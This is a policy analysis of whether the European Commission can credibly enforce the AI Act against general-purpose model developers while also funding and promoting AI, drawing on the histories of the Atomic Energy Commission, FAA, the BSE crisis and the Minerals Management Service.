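# The European Commission as both promoter and regulator of AI

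## The Commission's two roles in AI and the objection to combining them

The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU). It has 27 Commissioners, one from each member country, including its President, who since 2019 has been Ursula von der Leyen. The Commissioners make up the College of Commissioners, which takes the Commission's decisions. A civil service of departments, most called directorates-general, prepares those decisions and carries them out.

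The Commission does several jobs that national systems often give to separate bodies. It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the ministers of the member countries then amend and adopt. It runs EU spending programmes, including those for research and computing, and negotiates trade agreements for the Union. It also enforces some laws. It has long fined companies for breaking competition law, and it now polices the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

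The European Commission both promotes and regulates AI. It drafted the EU's AI law and later proposed changes to it. It also helps fund AI gigafactories (very large computing sites for training and running advanced models), and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the companies that develop such models. Critics object that a body with all these roles cannot credibly threaten penalties. Assessing that objection requires knowing what the law allows the Commission to do and who within it makes the decisions.

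### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and national authorities do most of the supervision of these uses. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products.

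Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the models the information they need, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced of these models, called systemic-risk models, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and intrusion, and test them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

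These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the location of a company's headquarters makes no difference and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

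The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules. Evaluators may ask for source code, for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and for as much access as the provider's own employees have. They may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what they tested. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach. Providers have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. But under the regulation the Commission "may" open proceedings and is not obliged to.

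### From a suspected breach to a decision

Suppose officials suspect a provider of releasing a systemic-risk model without a proper risk assessment. The case would start in the AI Office, which is part of the Commission department DG CONNECT. The Office has six units and more than 125 staff, according to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*. More recently, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in the AI Safety unit, as reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

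Two units would handle most of the case. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*, and the AI Safety unit provides technical knowledge of dangerous capabilities. Judging by their titles, the other four units mostly support research and adoption: excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. Promotion and supervision are therefore still largely separate at the unit level.

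The two roles are combined one level above the units. The director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, heads all six units, and the Office's tasks include both investigating infringements and enhancing the EU's competitiveness. Her superior is Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CONNECT since 2015. His department describes its work in the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* as "We support, fund and regulate", and wants Europe to become a leading continent in AI innovation. A director-general also allocates staff and money within the department, so a request from the AI Safety unit for ten more engineers would compete with requests from colleagues who run innovation policy.

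Von der Leyen's September 2024 mission letter (European Commission, 2024) asked Virkkunen to lead work on "boosting Artificial Intelligence innovation, making it safer and more trustworthy", to open supercomputers to AI start-ups within 100 days, and to write a strategy for industrial uses of AI. The letter calls for "rapid and effective enforcement actions" only under the DSA and the DMA. It does not name the AI Act, although a general instruction to implement the EU's digital rulebook would cover it. The omission may not mean much, since the duties on model developers were still almost a year away. The list of tasks on her official page, the European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen*, also mentions enforcement under the DSA and the DMA but not under the AI Act.

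The last step is the College, where Virkkunen's colleagues include Stéphane Séjourné for industrial strategy, Maroš Šefčovič for trade and economic security, Valdis Dombrovskis for simplifying EU rules, and Ekaterina Zaharieva for start-ups and research. Von der Leyen set out these responsibilities in the European Commission's *Organisation of responsibilities of the Members of the Commission* (2024). Not every portfolio is a reason for leniency, since Michael McGrath is responsible for consumer protection and the rule of law, and Teresa Ribera for competition.

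### Who can sign what

The Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), determine who can take which decisions. The College of Commissioners may delegate "management or administrative acts of a routine and recurring nature" to a Commissioner or a director-general. Most of these powers cannot be delegated further, but directors, and heads of unit if the Commissioner agrees, may receive the power to select projects and award certain grants and contracts. The director of the AI Office could therefore award a grant to an AI project but could not order an AI developer to change its model.

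A first fine on a major developer would almost certainly go to the College, because it would be hard to describe as routine. Lesser steps, such as a decision requesting access to a model, might qualify for delegation in time. Outsiders cannot check whether they already have, because the Commission keeps its registers of delegated powers on its intranet. Even an official who holds a delegated power must first consider whether "a political assessment" calls for referring the matter to the College.

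Before the Commissioners decide, the draft decision goes to the Legal Service and to every department with a legitimate interest in it. They normally have at least ten working days to respond, and silence counts as agreement. The departments for industry, trade or research could each claim an interest in a case against a large AI company. If one of them objects, the Commission cannot use its written procedure, in which a decision passes without a meeting unless a Commissioner intervenes. The Secretary-General, who assists the President and checks that drafts fit the Commission's priorities, may then mediate. Unless the objection is resolved, the Commissioners decide at a meeting whose agenda the President sets. The decision needs 14 votes, a majority of the 27 members. A decision that names a company counts as signed by the responsible Commissioner. The meeting is private, and any record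 of votes goes into classified minutes.

### The objection as an argument

The economic think tank Bruegel raised the objection in *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (March 2026), which describes the Commission as a once technocratic body that has become political, with geopolitical aims and the tools to pursue them. Bruegel sees two dangers: the Commission might enforce too little for fear of trade retaliation, or too much under protectionist pressure at home. It finds the case for an outside enforcer weaker for the AI Act than for the DSA.

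1. The Commission wants the European AI industry to grow, spends public money on it, and answers politically for the result.
2. It also wants things from foreign governments, above all that of the United States, where many of the largest model developers are based.
3. The AI Act leaves it wide discretion over whether to open a case, when, what to demand and how much to fine.
4. Applying the Act as its text and the facts warrant will sometimes set back those industrial or diplomatic aims.
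5. When the Commission holds back, no other body can take over the case, and few people will know that there was one.
6. Developers therefore have reason to expect that aims foreign to the Act will sway its enforcement, and the threat of a fine loses force.

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth and fifth steps. A defender of the arrangement can reply that firm rules help the industry because customers buy AI they trust, so the two aims conflict less often than critics suppose. There are also outside checks, such as a developer's right to challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or raise it. That check works better against over-enforcement than under-enforcement, since the court has little to review if the Commission never opens a case. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider, but they cannot force the Office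 to open a case.

Unlike a complaint about personal interests, such as the one reported in Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026), the argument does not depend on anyone's dishonesty. Replacing a Commissioner or an official would not change any of its premises.

### What "credible" means here

Enforcement is credible when developers expect the Commission to act if they break the rules and to leave them alone if they do not. Heavy fines are not the measure of that credibility. The Commission needs legal powers and staff who can evaluate a frontier model, but these are not enough if developers doubt its willingness to act.

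A little arithmetic shows why both halves of the definition matter. Let *p* be the chance that a developer in breach ends up with a fine, *q* the chance that a compliant developer gets one anyway, *F* the size of the fine and *c* the cost of complying. Leaving aside reputation and the risk of losing market access, compliance pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *c*.

The company with a €10 billion turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If it expects a fine for half of all breaches and none for good conduct, compliance is worth up to €150 million to it. That value falls to €30 million if the company believes fear of retaliation has cut the chance of a fine for a breach to one in ten. It also falls to €30 million if the chance stays at one half but the company sees a 40% risk of a politically motivated fine even when it complies. Because these values depend on what the developer believes,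 even an impartial Commission would deter too little if developers thought it was not impartial.

### Three ways in which the roles could interfere

Critics often run together three different mechanisms, which predict different things.

The Commission's stake in the industry's success could bias its regulation. A body that has put money and prestige into certain companies or computing sites stands to lose if they get into trouble. If this bias exists, the Commission would treat companies differently depending on their ties to it. A developer that trains its models in an EU-financed gigafactory would get longer deadlines or milder demands than an unsupported competitor in a similar case, and foreign rivals might face harsher demands. An early and severe decision against a European company with Commission backing would be strong evidence against such a bias.

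Putting conflicting goals under one leadership can do harm even if the leadership favours no particular developer. The same few people must deliver both growth and safety with limited time and staff. A new computing site has an opening date, whereas successful supervision consists largely of accidents that do not happen, so attention drifts to growth. One would then expect supervision to be lax towards all developers alike, with posts left empty, long informal talks in place of formal cases, and changes of pace whenever the leadership's priorities change. The AI Safety unit had no head for about eighteen months after the Office was set up, until the appointment reported in Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). The vacancy fits this prediction, but it also fits ordinary slow hiring, since the Office still had no lead scientific adviser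 at that point. Shared agendas are just as ambiguous. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) reports that representatives of the member countries reviewed the Commission's AI growth plan and the AI Act in one sitting in March 2026, which could be a sign of competing aims or simply of coordination.

The Commission could use enforcement as a bargaining chip because of its role in trade and diplomacy, even if the EU spent nothing on AI. If it did, enforcement should depend mostly on the diplomatic calendar and the developer's nationality. Cases against American companies would stall when a tariff deal was within reach and resume when talks broke down, with no change in the evidence. The Commission would hold finished drafts until after a summit. Cases against European developers would not follow this pattern unless their own governments had something to trade.

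The remedies differ too. Moving the investment programmes to another body would remove much of the financial stake, and giving supervision separate leadership would ease the conflict of goals. But neither change would stop the College of Commissioners from giving up a case in exchange for something else, as long as the College decides the case.

Counting fines cannot distinguish between these three mechanisms, because any of them could produce a year without fines, and so would full compliance. Comparisons between similar developers, comparisons of dates with the diplomatic calendar, and staff figures are more informative. Internal papers would be better still, but they are hard to get. The European Commission presumes that releasing files from DSA and DMA cases "and comparable administrative procedures" would harm protected interests, and this presumption probably covers proceedings against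 AI developers too.

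## 1974 to 2011: earlier regulators that also promoted their industry

Outsiders rarely see how a regulator weighs an industry's growth against safety, but after a disaster, inquiries can obtain the files and question the officials. They have done so for three American agencies that both promoted and regulated an industry (the Atomic Energy Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Minerals Management Service) and for the European Commission itself, which had both roles during the mad cow disease crisis of the 1990s.

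### Nuclear power: the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's atomic programmes, which were then mostly military. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Congress acted more out of fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead than because of a shortage of electricity. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that the AEC's functions "proved to be incompatible when they were carried out by a single agency". Both were historians at the agency that took over the AEC's safety work, so they were not quite neutral, but they also credit the AEC with careful rules and conservative engineering.

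Their best evidence is the AEC's handling of a proposed reactor near Detroit. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, a far more complex design than its predecessors, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was the first application under a programme in which the AEC supported demonstration plants. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported internally that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC had not yet decided on the permit when its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report.

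The agency's regulatory staff was more optimistic than the panel because the company had promised further tests. In August 1956 the commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, conceded that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before safety requirements had been met, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Walker and Wellock think officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors, and they do not accuse anyone of corruption. The problem was mostly conflicting goals under one leadership, although the AEC also had a stake in this project.

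Congressional staff then studied whether to split the agency and advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead gave the expert panel a legal basis, made its reports on licences public and required hearings on every reactor. The AEC put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved it to separate premises in 1963, but the same commissioners still made the final decisions.

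By the early 1970s the AEC was losing public trust. It opposed bills that would have let it regulate waste heat from reactors unless coal and oil plants faced the same rules, because it feared putting nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. When experiments cast doubt on the emergency systems for cooling an overheating reactor core, it rushed to issue interim rules to avoid alarming the public or delaying licences. The hearings that followed took 135 days and exposed disagreement among its own experts. A new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry in 1971 not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Walker and Wellock judge that his efforts to restore the agency's credibility had mixed results at best.

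Congress split the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From 19 January 1975, one new agency handled energy research and development and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), handled regulation (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Safety was one motive for the split. Another was faster licensing of plants, which President Nixon wanted after the Arab oil embargo. According to the NRC, supporters of nuclear power wanted the separation as much as critics did.

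The NRC's first major test did not support its later claim that the split ensured "credible oversight of the nuclear industry" (NRC, 2014). In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. The NRC was reluctant to apply new standards to older plants and had made little use of its power to fine. One serving NRC commissioner, quoted in the Commission's findings, thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

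Other failings had little to do with promotion. Both the NRC and the industry had studied large pipe breaks closely but neglected small faults and operator training. In response to the accident, the NRC tightened that training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and began to review operating data systematically. These were the best-documented improvements, and they came more than four years after the split. An agency that still had to promote reactors might have made them more slowly, but there is not enough evidence to tell.

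### Aviation: a change of wording

From the start, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was required both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety under the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. Public concern about airline safety rose after a series of fatal crashes in 1994, according to the FAA's own history. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics alleged that the duty to promote airlines had compromised the FAA's supervision of them.

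The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, blamed the airline and its maintenance contractor. It also blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold where the fire began. This finding identified weak regulation but did not establish whether the double mandate caused it.

In October 1996, before the board had reported, Congress removed the language about "promoting" aviation from the FAA's duties. Yet under the U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, the head of the FAA must still "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The agency also kept its operational work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025) lists air traffic control and airport grants among the programmes the FAA helps to run. Because so little changed in 1996, later accident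 figures cannot show what a real separation would achieve. Complaints that the FAA was too close to the industry also continued. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that the FAA had left too much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

### Mad cow disease: the Commission's own precedent

In March 1996 the British government acknowledged a probable link between BSE, or mad cow disease, and a fatal brain disease in people. The European Commission managed the European beef market under the common agricultural policy, and it also proposed and supervised the veterinary measures meant to keep infected meat away from consumers.

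*Euro MPs pull no punches in BSE inquiry* (Mann, 1997) describes the European Parliament's inquiry into BSE as the first it had completed. In his draft report, the Spanish member Manuel Medina Ortega accused the Commission of apparently putting the beef market ahead of public safety. He criticised the British government most harshly, accusing it of negligence in 12 areas (European Voice, 1997). In the February 1997 debate, he divided responsibility between the member countries and the EU institutions, and reproached the Commission for failing to take the necessary measures, according to Parltrack's *Allegations of infringements or maladministration in the application of Community law*. Parliament also found it very difficult to establish who had been responsible for what because the committee system was so intricate and opaque, Just Food reported.

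Parliament gave the Commission until the end of 1997 to reform or face a censure vote, which can force the whole College of Commissioners to resign. The Commission moved its scientific advisory committees from the departments for agriculture and industry to the one for consumer policy and health protection, and replaced the six committees with eight, a British minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1997). It also made the committees' work more open and announced 100 more inspectors, according to The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*. The new committees first met in November 1997.

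There is little evidence on the reform's results. The Commission's first follow-up report, as summarised by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, is the Commission's account of its own work. It covers steps taken, such as the restructuring itself, which don't show whether food became safer. Just Food noted that the Standing Veterinary Committee, which met in private, remained powerful. The reform separated only the scientific advice from the department that managed the beef market, and the College still took the Commission's decisions. In 2002 the EU separated advice further by creating the European Food Safety Authority.

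### Offshore oil: the Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, policed the safety of offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster as writing that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". MMS was itself the product of an earlier separation. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, Brian told lawmakers that the government had set it up because another agency was neglecting royalties, but that MMS then neglected both royalties and inspections. She also noted that one of its directors later worked for an industry trade association.

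The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and also found federal oversight inadequate. Its co-chairman, former senator Bob Graham, said that the conflict inside the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. He also said that the regulators were "consistently outmatched" and lacked expertise (KUNC, 2011). MMS had no rule requiring the pressure test that the rig's crew misread before the blowout. That gap might reflect the agency's interest in revenue or a poor understanding of deepwater wells.

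The government abolished MMS on 18 June 2010 and transferred its functions to a new bureau, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, objected that all parts of the new bureau still reported to the same senior official. They also wanted the safety office to pay enough to attract top engineers. In October 2011 the department divided the bureau again, separating leasing from safety. The inquiry had reported nine months earlier, so its verdict covers MMS and not the bodies that replaced it.

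### How far the comparison holds

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so a regulator that promoted its industry for decades without a serious accident leaves no critical report to cite. These four cases therefore can't show how often a double mandate leads to failure. Suppose there were 40 regulators with a double mandate and 40 without, and four in each group failed badly. Anyone who collected only the failures from the first group would have four alarming stories, even though the double mandate had made no difference. Estimating its effect requires comparing many regulators, as the economists' statistical studies of regulator independence do. A list of double mandates also leaves out accidents like Three Mile Island, which happened under the NRC, a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power.

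Separating promotion from regulation would not have fixed everything that went wrong, either. It might well have changed the Detroit decision, because a body responsible only for safety would have had no reactor programme to protect. But a separate offshore regulator paying the same salaries would still have lacked engineers who understood deepwater drilling. In the BSE affair, secrecy and the British government's conduct mattered at least as much as the Commission's interest in the beef market. Detroit is the most persuasive example of a double mandate leading to failure, because Vance's words show a decision-maker weighing the programme's timetable against an open safety question. The link is weaker in the other three cases.

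The separation between regulating and promoting an industry can also weaken over time. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, and a year later the agency announced its largest reorganisation since 1987, partly to improve "alignment with national priorities" for deploying nuclear technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC was never fully independent of the rest of government. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* says the current reforms have made the NRC more efficient, but warns that careless further changes could undermine its independence and public confidence, which both helped nuclear power grow in the past.

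Of the four, the AEC most resembles the Commission in its AI role. Both began promoting the industry partly for fear of falling behind other countries, and both spent public money on showpiece projects. Assessing the safety of a young technology also depends heavily on judgement, so hopes for the industry can influence the result. The AEC had separate regulatory staff and outside experts, much as the AI Office has separate units, but the AEC's commissioners could overrule both the staff and the experts. That history is relevant to proposals to separate supervision inside the Commission while leaving the final decision with the College.

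The Commission differs substantially from these earlier regulators, though. AI developers do not need a licence from it before they release a model, so it is under no pressure to rush approvals. The AEC's decision to grant the Detroit permit was recorded with a date, a vote and a dissent, whereas a Commission decision not to pursue an AI developer may leave no public record. The Commission spends money on AI but, unlike MMS, does not collect royalties from the companies it supervises. No disaster has yet led to an official inquiry into its supervision of AI models.

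The Commission differs from these earlier regulators most in whom it supervises. The AEC and MMS oversaw mainly domestic industries that their own government wanted to expand, and critics of all four bodies said they were too lenient. The Commission supervises many American AI developers, so it could also be too strict, as Bruegel warns. None of the four regulators had to negotiate tariffs with the home government of the companies it supervised, so their records offer almost no guidance on whether enforcement would become a bargaining chip in trade talks.

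## 2021 to 2024: how the AI supervisor came to sit inside the Commission

The EU combined the promotion and supervision of AI more gradually than Congress gave the AEC its two civilian roles, which it did in a single law in 1954. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models and left most enforcement to national authorities. A European Artificial Intelligence Board would coordinate those authorities, and the Commission would have a leading role on it.

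Even that limited part drew criticism from the EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB, which is made up of national authorities, and the EDPS, which is responsible for the EU institutions. Their *EDPB EDPS Joint Opinion AI Regulation* (2021) argued that the Commission's "predominant role" in the Board conflicted with the need for a European AI body free of political influence. They wanted the Board to have more autonomy and the right to act on its own initiative. They also had something to gain, since they proposed that data protection authorities should supervise AI in each country.

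### Parliament's independent office

In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members steering the bill through the European Parliament, proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office. It would have its own funding, staff and legal personality, so it could act and be sued in its own name. PYMNTS described it as almost a new EU agency, independent but accountable to Parliament and to the Council, where the member countries' ministers meet.

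The office's powers were modest. It would train national authorities, lend them technical expertise, give opinions on standards and report each year on how the Act was working. If national authorities seriously disagreed about which of them should handle a case, it would issue a binding decision within three months. PYMNTS mentions no power to fine developers. Parliament's negotiators were designing an independent coordinator, and a body with the Commission's present powers over AI models was not yet under discussion.

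DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* welcomed the plan on behalf of small technology companies. The association thought a central body of experts could cope better with complex and opaque AI systems. It also feared that the cost of complying with the Act would leave Europe dependent on AI made elsewhere, so it wanted the agency to monitor innovation and help small companies find funding and investment. One precedent it cited was the European Atomic Energy Community, which European governments founded in the 1950s to help a nuclear industry grow. DIGITAL SME therefore wanted an agency that was independent but still combined the roles of promoting and supervising AI.

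Conservative members of Parliament had already resisted an AI agency because of the cost. Some member countries had resisted it too, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*. They stood to lose power as well as money, since an office that could decide which country handled a case would have had authority over their national regulators.

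Parliament adopted its version of the Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The text provided for a European Artificial Intelligence Office as an independent body of the Union with its seat in Brussels. Members voted on the whole bill, so the large majority is weak evidence of how many of them cared about the office.

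### The December 2023 compromise

By the final negotiations, the Act was also going to cover general-purpose models. Negotiators provisionally agreed that riskier models would face extra duties, including model assessments, monitoring of systemic risks and cybersecurity. In the same talks, they gave the AI Office companies to supervise and dropped the plan to make it independent. They agreed to put it under the Commission instead, possibly with its own budget line, as Mangin reported in *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*.

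There were practical reasons for this choice. The rules on models would apply a year after the Act entered into force, which left little time to set up, house and staff an agency. The Commission already had a digital department and had just taken on a similar job under the DSA. Verfassungsblog's *Independence as a Desideratum* (2025) traces how that happened. The Commission's 2020 proposal for the DSA had left the largest platforms mainly to national authorities, but in 2021 the member countries decided to give the Commission exclusive powers over their most important duties. The member countries may have wanted an enforcer that could stand up to very large companies, or feared that those companies would capture national authorities, as critics said had happened with data protection.

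*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points to the Irish Data Protection Commission, whose treatment of large technology companies had led to disputes with other authorities. To anyone worried about weak national enforcement, the European Commission looked like the stronger and more neutral alternative, and its interest in promoting AI was a less familiar problem.

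In early 2024 several governments still wanted the new office's mandate "readjusted and scaled down", according to Mangin in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*. France offered to host part of the office. The French economy ministry said it intended to be very closely involved in the office's work "since it is a service and not an agency", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

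The final Act kept Parliament's name for the office but changed what it meant. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* describes the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement and supervise the Act, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office has no legal personality. Novelli and colleagues explain that it prepares decisions and gives advice, but the Commission makes the binding decisions.

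The Board remained alongside the AI Office. Each member country has one representative, one of whom chairs the Board, and the AI Office attends without a vote. This largely addresses the data protection bodies' 2021 complaint, but the Board is only advisory. It cannot make binding decisions in disputes between national authorities, so that part of Parliament's plan was dropped too.

The wording became more confusing in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends the Office's supervision from models to many AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same corporate group develops both the system and the underlying model. It also extends that supervision to AI built into the largest online platforms. The new articles provide for "the AI Office" to inspect premises, accept binding commitments from companies and impose fines, much as a law founding an agency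 would. But Parliament and the Council left the definition of the Office unchanged, so these powers still belong to the Commission.

### What the founding decision asks of the Office

The Commission set up the AI Office on 24 January 2024, before Parliament and the Council had formally adopted the Act. Thierry Breton, then Commissioner for the internal market, signed the decision. The tasks below come from the *Commission Decision of 24.1.2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The division into supervision and promotion is a judgement about each task's main purpose, and the decision does not use these labels.

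| Task | Article | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models | 3(1)(a) | Supervision |
| Monitor how the rules on these models apply and watch for unforeseen risks | 3(1)(b), (c) | Supervision |
| Investigate possible infringements, collect complaints and evaluate models | 3(1)(d) | Supervision |
| Coordinate with enforcement of the DSA and the DMA | 3(1)(e) | Supervision |
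| Support the rules on banned practices and high-risk systems | 3(1)(f) | Supervision |
| Help prepare Commission decisions, detailed rules, guidance and standards, and promote uniform application | 3(2)(a)–(d) | Supervision |
| Support regulatory sandboxes | 3(2)(e) | Both |
| Review the Act, help set up its governance and run the Board's secretariat | 3(2)(f)–(h) | Supervision |
| Encourage codes of practice and monitor their use | 3(2)(i) | Supervision |
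| Consult developers, scientists, civil society and the open-source community | 4 | Supervision |
| Contribute to international work on AI rules and on innovation policy | 2(2)(a), 7 | Both |
| Foster policies that bring society and industry the benefits of AI | 2(2)(b), 5(1) | Promotion |
| Speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI that adds to EU competitiveness and growth, and work with start-ups | 2(2)(c) | Promotion |
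| Monitor AI markets and technologies | 2(2)(d) | Both |
| Help other departments use AI and raise awareness of its risks | 5(2)(b) | Mostly promotion |

Most of the tasks are supervisory, and the decision calls the promotional ones "additional". The Office must promote "trustworthy" AI, and a defender of this arrangement could read that as AI that complies with the rules, in which case the two roles support each other. But the decision does not establish which role takes priority when they conflict. It gives the Office's staff no protection from instructions and requires the Office to follow the Commission's internal processes and DG CONNECT's annual management plan.

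The roles of promoter and regulator can overlap closely in a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time with guidance from the authority that supervises it. The Digital Omnibus on AI allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems under its exclusive supervision, with priority for smaller companies. The Office could therefore advise a company on a product and later have to investigate it. National authorities that run sandboxes face the same difficulty, so the overlap would remain if an independent agency took over.

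Novelli and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how the promotional role might affect the Office's judgement. They suggest that if a company built a health care system that used sensitive personal data, the AI Office might stress the system's innovative value while the EDPB insisted on strict data protection.

Four of the Office's six units mostly support research and adoption, so its structure gives promotion more weight than the list of tasks does. This may be partly because of how the Commission staffed it. The founding decision required the Office's permanent officials to come from within DG CONNECT, which already had a directorate for AI and digital industry. The Office therefore began with people and programmes from an established policy of promoting AI, whereas supervising AI models was new.

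### Complaints about staff and money

The governments' first concerns were staffing and funding. *Next steps for the AI Office* (European Commission, 2024), a presentation to member countries on 30 January 2024, estimated that the Office would need 100 full-time staff. The Commission planned to recruit 80 from elsewhere and transfer 20 from within, according to *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024). Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked where the money would come from and whether the Office would have enough people. The Commission replied that the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027 had not allowed for extra funding.

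The Office's money came from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds projects in areas such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. Under the decision that founded the Office, the programme's administrative budget covers non-permanent staff, and its artificial intelligence budget covers operating costs. A programme meant to build up Europe's digital capacity therefore also pays for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

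Hiring was slow at first. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* described the Office as understaffed and leaderless, and reported complaints from three members of Parliament. The Commission named Lucilla Sioli head of the Office in late May 2024, according to Euronews' *AI Act*. The Office has since grown beyond the 100 staff first estimated, although its total includes the units that support research and adoption.

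Novelli and colleagues noticed a legal gap behind these complaints. The AI Act required member countries to give national authorities enough money, infrastructure and qualified staff, but contained no similar provision for the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus on AI partly closed the gap in 2026. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither sets a figure or changes the EU's normal budget procedure.

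### Who has to be independent

The amendment left a second gap, on independence. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias, but does not put the AI Office under the same duty. The imbalance is sharper in the DSA. As Verfassungsblog points out, the DSA requires the national authorities that enforce it to act with "complete independence", but has no similar requirement for the Commission.

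The Treaty on European Union does require the Commission to be completely independent and forbids Commissioners to take instructions from any government, but no similar rule shields enforcement from the rest of the Commission. The treaty rule would apply if a prime minister told a Commissioner to drop a case, but not if the Commissioner dropped it to protect an investment programme or a trade deal, since those are the Commission's own policies.

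Verfassungsblog finds early signs of both over-enforcement and under-enforcement under the DSA. Before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X during the 2024 US election campaign, Breton published a letter warning Musk about harmful content that might spread to the EU. Critics accused Breton of interfering in an election, and several civil society groups asked him to stop politicising the law. After Trump returned to office, the Commission was reportedly considering the risk of antagonising him in deciding how much to fine X. The letter is better evidence because it is public, whereas the report about X concerns private deliberations and does not establish that they changed the fine.

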